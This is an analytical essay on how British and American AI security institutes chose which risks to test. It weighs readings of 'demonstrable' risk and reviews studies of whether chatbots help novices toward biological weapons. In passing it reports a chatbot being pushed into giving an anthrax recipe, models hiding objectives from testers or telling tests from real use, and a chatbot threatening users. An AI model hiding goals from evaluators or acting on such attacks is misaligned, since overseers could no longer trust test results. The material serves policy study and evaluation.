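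In July 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the government abolished DSIT, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reported, but the institute survived. It moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. That October the government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

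But the subjects a government accepts can change. System autonomy disappeared from the American list within eight months of President Biden's memorandum. In Britain, it has instead gained prominence. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes Burnham as saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and he has asked companies to work with the institute on new standards. An official who chose subjects in early 2025 by guessing which would last might well have dropped autonomy.

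The Johns Hopkins center urged the administration to work with Congress on a bill that would give the American institute a legal basis, its own funding and congressional oversight, so that it would not have to rely on a popular subject for protection. Such a law would probably do more for the institute's stability than the choice of which risks it tests for, and it would also work if the institute had a broad remit.

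### What became of the British work on bias

Kyle's other defence was that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. Critics doubted this from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to address such harms outside the AI Security Institute. Ten days after Munich, Kyle said the work fell under the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as their suppliers claim and meet the relevant standards.

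The Challenge was a grant competition that was nearly over. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, had launched it in October 2023, and applications closed that December, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). It gave a little over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, within five or six weeks of Kyle's letter. The British institute's £360 million is nearly 800 times as much. The comparison is rough because it sets a grant scheme against a whole organisation, but it gives an idea of the scale of the alternative Kyle was proposing.

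The unit behind the Challenge had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, with about 33 full-time staff in early 2024, and was gone by the time of Kyle's letter. In January 2025, a month before the letter, the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that DSIT was dividing up its work. Public-sector projects went to the Government Digital Service, and AI assurance went to the new AI Opportunities Unit. The announcement did not explicitly assign work on bias or fairness to any team, although some of it may have moved under "responsible use of AI".

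Later answers to Parliament did little to clear this up. In *Innovation*, Murray (2025), a DSIT minister, repeated the January list. A day later, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, Murray (2025) replied to members who had asked how many people now did work equivalent to the old unit's. He gave no number and wrote that there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service.

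Some work continued, and two of the funded projects produced tools that developers can use to check their own systems. The UK government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) launched an ethics framework and a self-assessment tool that December, as AI spread through public services. These are useful, but they don't replace a team that tests the most advanced models before release. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes the culture department as the new lead on misinformation. RUSI also notes that the government's 2025 National Security Strategy treated disinformation as a threat to social cohesion, so the word "security" cannot by itself explain why the institute's list omits disinformation.

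A defender could give a better answer than Kyle's by pointing to regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission both supported the Challenge, and the Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics such as race and sex whether or not a computer makes the decision. But the case for leaving bias to others cannot rest on a lack of evidence. DSIT reported that all four projects in the programme Kyle cited had found some level of bias, the risk he had excluded. The Alan Turing Institute's team had a mild result, finding no significant gap in how a model read financial text about the Global North and the Global South, though the model's performance on real news was inconsistent.

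### Ties to defence and industry

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the security remit. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was shifting its focus to the military use of advanced AI. Khlaaf (2025) warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the AI Security Institute's new name.

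Her paper with Sarah Myers West makes the argument at greater length. In established engineering, a system is safe if its risk of causing harm, in a specific use, falls below a limit that society has accepted. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers also limit how often individual safeguards may fail. The strictest level in common use allows at most one failure for every 10,000 times a safeguard is needed. A "safety case" is the argument and evidence that a system meets its limit.

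Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies and safety organisations have kept this vocabulary but dropped the numbers. Their capability tests show what a model can do in general, and their red-teaming looks for harmful outputs without considering any particular use. Defence officials who know the older meanings may take a good result as proof that a model is fit for military work. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the looser vocabulary made safety easier to mock. They cite Vance's Paris speech, in which he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" but called for reliable power plants, which depend on the safety engineering he seemed to be dismissing.

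The best reply is that misuse tests have a different purpose from safety certification. An engineer certifying a targeting system checks that it will work without killing the wrong people, while the British testers check whether an attacker could get dangerous help from a chatbot that is working normally. The New York Times report in The Indian Express describes them bombarding one with automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. They share such findings with the companies, which try to fix the fault, and it is hard to see a successful attack as proof that a chatbot is safe. Kyle also said that testing was "not a barrier to market access", so the institute has no formal approval to give. Cutting the institute's tie with the defence laboratory would mostly leave its testers knowing less about weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticise military AI, mention the British institute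 only in passing, and accept that capability tests can be constructive when they follow proper safety methods.

This reply is a much weaker answer to the worry about industry. The institute tests models with their developers' agreement, while ministers seek some of the same developers as partners for growth. Kyle also said in Munich that the government could not discuss its test results publicly, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the scrutiny is superficial. But the security remit did not create the institute's dependence on developers, because testing for bias before release would require permission from the same companies.

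## What "demonstrable" can mean, and which risks pass each test

The US Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable", so the fairest way to judge the word is to try the meanings an official could reasonably have given it. Other fields offer little guidance because they use different standards of evidence. Health officials generally want randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept forecasts based on theory.

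### Five readings

On the strictest reading, a risk is demonstrable if the harm has already happened and investigators can trace it to AI. Kyle used roughly this standard in Munich when he spoke of harms "happening right now". A few weeks earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had sorted risks in a similar way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 96 experts who contributed to it. They described several harms as well established, including scams, sexual images made without consent, privacy violations and biased outputs. They put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a separate group, for which evidence was "gradually emerging". Kyle had co-signed a foreword to the report, and Bengio's advisory panel included a nominee from the US Commerce Department.

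The *International AI Safety Report 2026* now counts cybersecurity among the risks with robust evidence, and describes criminals and state-linked attackers using AI in their operations. Biological attacks have not moved into that group.

An official might instead call a risk demonstrable once a model has shown the dangerous ability in a test. Both institutes run such tests, and the results can be striking. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But a model can have a dangerous ability without having caused any harm. The 2026 edition also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

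Uplift is a harder test to meet because it requires a comparison with the tools people already have. Bengio's experts reported that in new experiments a model had sometimes produced better plans for biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company then raised its own assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". Producing a plan is still far from producing a weapon. The uplift test also assumes that somebody is trying to do harm, so it is an awkward fit for bias, where the natural comparison is between the model and the recruiter or doctor whose judgment it replaces. It does not fit loss of control, at least when no human attacker is involved.

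A risk can pass the test of precedent even if no AI was involved. In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. These attacks prove that some people want to use such weapons and can get hold of them, but their implications for AI are much less clear. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists and still made impure sarin. That could mean the cult would have killed more people with better advice, or that the hard part was making and spreading the agent, which a chatbot cannot do. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would have had little to learn from a language model.

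Finally, "demonstrable" could describe a claim that an accepted test can prove wrong. If a developer claims that a model cannot find a certain kind of software flaw, a tester can refute the claim by getting the model to find one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that watching a model's behaviour can show that a capability is present or put limits on the model's bias. They argue that it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They want testers to examine models' internal workings as well, but concede that the methods for doing so are not yet mature enough to close this gap.

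Bias does well on this reading, but secrecy counts against the weapons risks. Bengio's experts found it hard to assess biological and chemical risk partly because governments classify much of the research. Cyber testing in the United States is also moving toward classification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for advanced cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it. The test may be excellent, but outsiders cannot use it to prove the director wrong.

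The table applies the five readings to six risks. The verdicts are judgments based on evidence published up to 2026, and classified files could change some of them.

| Risk | Harm traced to AI | Capability measured | Uplift shown | Precedent without AI | Test that could refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Yes: criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations | Yes: AI agents find flaws in real software | Partly: AI speeds up some of the work, but the size of the gain is uncertain | Yes: the NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage in 2017 | Yes: an attack on a test system either works or fails |
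| Biological weapons | No: nobody has publicly traced an attack to AI | Yes: models give expert-level laboratory instructions | Partly: models have helped with plans, but researchers dispute how much they help in a laboratory | Yes: the 2001 anthrax letters | Partly: testers can check the advice but cannot build the weapon |
| Chemical weapons | No: there is no public case here either | Yes, to a degree: models can help to design toxic compounds | Unclear: published trials have concentrated on biology | Yes: the 1995 sarin attack | Partly: testers face the same limit as with biology |
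| Bias | Yes: this is among the best-established harms | Yes: models ranked identical CVs differently by name | Unclear: the answer depends on whose judgment the model replaces | Yes: employers discriminated long before AI | Yes, once somebody has chosen a measure of fairness |
| Misinformation | Partly: real campaigns exist, but their effects are hard to isolate | Yes: AI-written text changes people's beliefs in experiments | Partly: AI can match human writers and produce far more text | Yes: governments spread propaganda long before AI | Partly: an experiment can measure changed beliefs but not a changed election |
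| Loss of control | Yes in the weak sense, no in the strong sense | Partly: models show some of the abilities it would require | Does not apply: there is no attacker to help | Barely: the Morris worm of 1988 spread further than its author intended, but people stopped it | Partly: a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule out a hidden objective |

### Which reading fits the American list

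No column matches the Commerce Department's examples by passing the first three risks and failing the other three. The examples were not a complete list, but one would still expect them to be the clearest cases of whatever "demonstrable" means.

Requiring a harm already traced to AI nearly reverses the department's choice, since bias passes and both biological and chemical weapons fail. Almost every risk passes if the test is a measured capability. Uplift matches the department's choice better than either of these tests, but bias and loss of control fail it because the concept fits them poorly, not because anyone has looked for evidence and found none. Misinformation passes the uplift test, with at least as strong a case as chemical weapons. Precedent is the only test that clearly separates biological and chemical weapons from loss of control, but bias and misinformation pass it too.

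A defender of the list could argue that the government should test for dangers that have happened before and could kill very many people at once. This combination of precedent and severity is the most promising one. It keeps biological and chemical weapons on the list but excludes bias, because its harms are spread over many separate decisions, and loss of control, because it has no real precedent.

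Cyber-attacks, the first item on the list, do not clearly pass the combined test. NotPetya caused enormous financial damage, but it was not a mass-casualty event. A hacker could in principle kill many people by attacking a power grid or a water supply, but counting that possibility means relying on a forecast. Counting chemical and biological terrorism as a mass-casualty risk also means relying on a forecast, because the sarin attack and the anthrax letters killed fewer than 25 people between them. There are larger chemical precedents, such as Iraq's 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed thousands, but an army carried out that attack. Misinformation is also harder to exclude than it looks. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a radio station broadcast false claims and calls to kill. Researchers disagree about how many deaths the broadcasts caused, but few would call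 them harmless.

If the official asks for measured capability instead of precedent, and still requires severity, biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber-attacks all have a good claim to count as demonstrable risks. So does loss of control, because models already show some of the abilities it would require. The resulting list is closer to President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which includes system autonomy as its fourth risk, than to Lutnick's statement.

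Lutnick's three examples are all deliberate attacks of kinds that security agencies already watched for. What they have in common is who causes the harm and which officials deal with it, not how well anyone has demonstrated the risk.

### A sum with invented figures

The argument from severity is less clear-cut when the probability of the catastrophe is uncertain. To take invented figures, suppose a documented harm affects 1,000 people a year and costs £10,000 per case, or £10 million a year. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, and that estimates of its yearly probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The catastrophe's expected cost is then between £10 million and £1 billion a year.

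The catastrophe's expected cost therefore equals that of the documented harm on the lowest estimate and is a hundred times as large on the highest, although nobody has demonstrated the catastrophe. This result depends on the size of the loss and the width of the probability range. If the loss is £100 billion instead, the expected cost runs from £1 million to £100 million, and either harm could be the larger. Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how the analyst weights the probabilities. With the original loss, treating every probability in the range as equally likely gives an expected cost of £505 million, while treating each tenfold step as equally likely gives about £215 million.

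The documented figure may be wrong as well. If officials hear of only one case in a hundred, the true cost is £1 billion a year, equal to the highest estimate for the catastrophe. AI harms present this problem. The 2026 international report describes AI-enabled scams and blackmail as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the catastrophe is. An official could use the same figures to ask for tests of biological knowledge, to guard against an engineered pandemic, or tests of autonomy, to guard against loss of control. A minister who accepted only the first request would need a reason to think loss of control much less likely, less damaging or harder to prevent. According to Bengio, some experts in early 2025 thought loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought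 it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

"Harder to prevent" may be the minister's best argument. An institute should consider both the size of a harm and how much of it testing can prevent. With the same invented figures, testing that halved the documented harm would save £5 million a year. Testing that cut the chance of the catastrophe by 1% would save between £100,000 and £10 million. Developers can at least try to block a model's answers about nerve agents once testers have found them, but it is less clear what anyone should do about a hidden objective that testers cannot see. That would be a reasonable argument for putting weapons first, but neither government made it.

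Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, reject calculations of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters offer personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Policymakers may not know whether a given policy would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

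This is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but it applies to an AI-assisted pandemic as well as to loss of control. The institutes would still have to rank the risks, and an explicit range at least lets other people see the assumptions behind the ranking.

### How much evidence to wait for

Bengio's experts described the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes improve suddenly, and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave it unprepared or unable to prevent the harm.

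The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but covers fewer risks. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks", and leaves the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. It explains that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. The scientists narrowed their subject partly because weak evidence made some risks more in need of their attention, which is close to the opposite of a rule that favours demonstrable risks.

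Describing the dilemma does not resolve it, and it is much more serious for some policies than for others. An unfounded ban deprives people of a useful model, while a voluntary test that finds nothing uses only some staff time. Bengio's experts suggested two ways to reduce the dilemma: agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguard, or requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The second option reverses the burden of proof in Lutnick's phrase, which requires somebody to demonstrate the danger. But if Seth and Sankarapu are right, no developer can yet prove by ordinary testing that a model has no hidden objective.

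Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object more directly to the demand for proof, arguing that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so they detect a model's openly prejudiced remarks more easily than the subtler associations that remain after training. A good record is also weak evidence that a disaster won't happen, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it.

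They also collect statements from people who wanted more evidence before the government acted. These statements don't fit the view that such a standard favours weapons risks over bias. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Lofgren's version of the standard would have removed chemical and biological weapons from Lutnick's list. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center, made a similar claim about discrimination by AI.

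Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is the first type, and a nutrition label is the second. Ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 measures that would produce information about AI, none tied to a particular risk, and put government institutes first. Of the 15, by their count, Britain had only an institute in February 2025, while the United States had an institute and two partial proposals, on registering models and reporting computing power.

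Both governments therefore depended heavily on their institutes for new evidence, which makes it odd to limit an institute to "demonstrable" risks. If a risk is demonstrable only once somebody has demonstrated it, the institute must wait for others to do the work it exists to do. That problem disappears if a risk counts as demonstrable whenever a test could reveal it, but tests can also reveal the abilities that loss of control would require.

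Casper and colleagues' case has two weak points. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation in the 1960s, but by then doctors had substantial evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the companies were disputing it. For AI-assisted weapons or loss of control in the strong sense, the decisive evidence may not exist yet. The measures Casper and colleagues propose also apply equally to every risk, so they give a small institute little help in deciding what to test.

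One paper that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence and warned that legislators who misunderstand a risk may do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues complain that the paper's milestones are too vague to act on and that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The disclosure complaint is serious because readers might weigh a call for caution differently if they knew it came partly from people whom regulation could affect.

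The two sides are closer, though, than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors set the high standard of evidence for policies that are hard to undo, and they also asked for more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of harm after a model's release. Under their rule, officials would need strong evidence to restrict a model but much less to examine it, and a voluntary test commits a government to very little. Thin evidence on a subject is therefore no reason, under this rule, for an institute to avoid it.

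Narayanan and Kapoor, who are the most sceptical about catastrophe, define "speculative", which the political debate had not done. They call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements effectively ruled this out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, since no measurement now could show that its chance is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect companies to notice such a system early, for example when a robot asked to get paperclips quickly steals them, and not to give it more important work.

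Like the others, their definition does not produce Lutnick's list. The risk of a sarin attack is above zero, but the *extra* risk from AI might not be, if a lack of materials and practical skill stops most attackers. Research could settle that, so the AI part of the risk is also speculative by this definition. Narayanan and Kapoor also have different priorities from the Commerce Department. They think that if AI develops like earlier technologies, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press will matter far more than the catastrophes. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

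The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since astronomers resolved the uncertainty through further observation. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that companies will catch a dangerous system early also depends on the system behaving the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

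Yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose research on speculative risks. They object to the government limiting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a voluntary test does not limit anyone's freedom. Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb unpredictable shocks. It includes funding research on risks, protecting whistleblowers and requiring reports of harmful incidents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

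Casper and colleagues' 15 measures also include whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so people who disagree deeply about catastrophic risk agree on much of what a government should do first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, similarly calls on governments to set up systems through which leading developers report evidence. In February 2025, according to Casper and colleagues, neither Britain nor the United States required developers to report serious incidents.

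## The objection that AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons are themselves unproven

Biological and chemical weapons are two of the US Commerce Department's three examples of demonstrable risks, yet nobody has publicly traced an attack of either kind to an AI system. Terrorists have used such weapons, but a sceptic can still ask how much a chatbot would help them. If it would help very little, the department's list includes the kind of risk that the word "demonstrable" was meant to exclude.

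### What the sceptics argue

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made this case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), two months before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. The paper's 13 authors include Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who have since disagreed about how much evidence AI policy needs. Four of the 13 worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers with an interest in how governments regulate them.

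The objection starts from what its proponents call the biorisk chain. An attacker has to form the intention, turn it into a plan, make a live agent, test it and release it. A language model mostly helps with information needed early in the chain, much of which is already public. The fair comparison is therefore between an attacker who has a language model and one who has only the internet. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models offered nothing new "beyond what is already available on the internet".

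The later stages require equipment, materials and hands-on experience. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They found no study of whether better information made anyone more likely to succeed at those stages.

Two studies from 2024 seemed to support this objection. The think tank RAND had 45 people plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well, and the plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift.

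Studies of this size can easily miss a real effect. Peppin and colleagues criticised the research as immature, but inferred from it that the language models of the day did not "meaningfully increase" the risk of an attack. That is a stronger claim than saying nobody had proved an increase. They were more careful about the future, and wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biological risk. They published an updated version of the paper at a conference in Athens about three weeks after Lutnick's statement (Peppin 2025).

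Later sceptics have focused on practical skill. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiology professor at the University of Michigan, who warns that there is much more to making a dangerous virus than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), similarly counts uplift as real only when AI raises a beginner's practical skills to competence.

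High test scores would not satisfy critics who consider these weapons unproven. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks evaluators to name the attacker, the tools that attacker already has, and the obstacle the model removes. Few published tests specify all three.

### Models against experts on paper

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It tests the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the questions that matched their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Hindustan Times reported that the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% by May 2026.

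The experts' score of 22% is better than it looks. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten. The experts also worked under conditions that are unusual for virologists, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no chance to consult colleagues.

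The models still have a large lead under the same rules, so the test is good evidence that they know a lot of practical virology. But SecureBio left explicitly hazardous material out of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, therefore describes the test as measuring knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Kyle's evidence in Munich was of the same type. He based his claim that models had reached PhD level in chemistry and biology on tests by his own institute, the UK AI Security Institute, which published the figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The institute had written more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and kept them private. Its human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best score was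 about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61% of the marks.

Kyle was right about biology, but the position in chemistry is less clear. In its summary, the UK AI Security Institute puts models past the expert level in both subjects, but in its detailed account it dates only the biology result and describes chemistry as "quickly catching up". "PhD-level" is also slightly generous, because the institute accepted some people without doctorates as equivalent, such as professionals with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who need not be laboratory scientists. In an online summary of its findings, the institute warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

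The institute therefore also tested other skills. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Until mid-2025, models were much worse than a PhD student at diagnosing a problem from a photograph, but then they overtook the experts at that too. They still struggled to complete one common genetic design task from start to finish, even when they could find all the information it required.

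*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biology problems that take several steps and require software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a related experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. This bears on the sceptics' case because a robot doesn't depend on a trained biologist's manual skill. But somebody still has to get access to the robot, supply it, and use what it produces.

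Even the developers are not satisfied with these tests. On 6 November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 tasks based on ordinary laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI explains that tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss such data, because researchers choose their clearest images for publication.

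### Novices with a chatbot but no laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for an experiment to recover a virus. It gave one group the internet and another a leading AI model. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds compare successes with failures, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean the group with AI was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, to use an invented figure, their odds would be one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The effect is still large, and it differs from the results of the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies. Better models may not fully explain that difference, because the tasks also differed.

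The institute judged feasibility with a ten-point marking scheme and checked some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory, so it tested more than whether the instructions sounded plausible. But the non-experts in the comparison only had to write instructions, and the sceptics doubt whether non-experts could follow them.

Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size across eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some novices had up to 13 hours for a single task. The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of them.

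The study was small, with ten people answering all the multiple-choice and written questions and another 47 doing the programming tasks. Participants knew whether they had AI, which can affect effort. A few found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. These problems seem unlikely to explain away a fourfold difference, but they make its exact size uncertain.

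On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than the novices did using them. On the virology test, novices with AI reached only 28%. People evidently ignored good answers, asked poor questions or could not tell good advice from bad. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how well a novice will do with it. The safeguards did not hold the novices back much, since nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting information that could have harmful uses.

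### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of novices' hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

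For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day without human guidance. Their tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered before the trial began, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, as did five of the 76 with only the internet.

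| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Success rate with AI, relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 times (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept human cells growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times, just short of statistical significance |
| Kept human cells growing, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 times, statistically significant |
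| Typical task, estimated afterwards from the pooled results | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result does not show any uplift, but it doesn't rule it out, because only nine people in the whole trial finished the sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' counts equal. The interval for the effect runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

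The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They chose the size of the trial assuming success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. They calculated that, at the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combines the results of all the tasks. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped on a typical task at about 86%, but the interval still includes 1, which would mean no effect. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guess for another trial to test, but weaker evidence than the main result. The model is more useful for setting a rough upper limit, since it suggests that AI was unlikely to multiply the average novice's success on a typical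 task by more than about 2.6.

Other parts of the trial favour AI. Of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into a finished product, but the trial cannot show whether they would.

More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which biologists usually learn from a mentor and which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. Five people completed the whole core sequence without AI. These results support the sceptics' claim that useful information is already public, but they weaken, at least for some steps, the claim that the need for practical skill will keep beginners out.

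Active Site's trial probably overstates what a real novice could do, because Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. The trial may also understate what AI can do for a determined user, because participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never gave a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

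### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Whether newer ones would help more depends on why the participants failed. A more accurate chatbot could help if the earlier one misled them, but might not help much if they lacked manual skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks. They looked at a genetic assembly task that begins with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (about 21%) went on to succeed, which seemed to point to poor laboratory skills.

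But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 people had reached the laboratory stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, roughly double the earlier figure.

SecureBio's reanalysis attributes a good part of the novices' failure to the models' advice rather than to poor practical skill. SecureBio reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. But the reanalysis is retrospective. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, and those who got bad advice might have failed anyway. SecureBio also has some interest in the question because it produces tests of biological risk, although its figures come from records that others could check.

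Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the trial, gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times, saying that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers. The participants who had AI seem to have noticed, since they came to think it less helpful between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, participants without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

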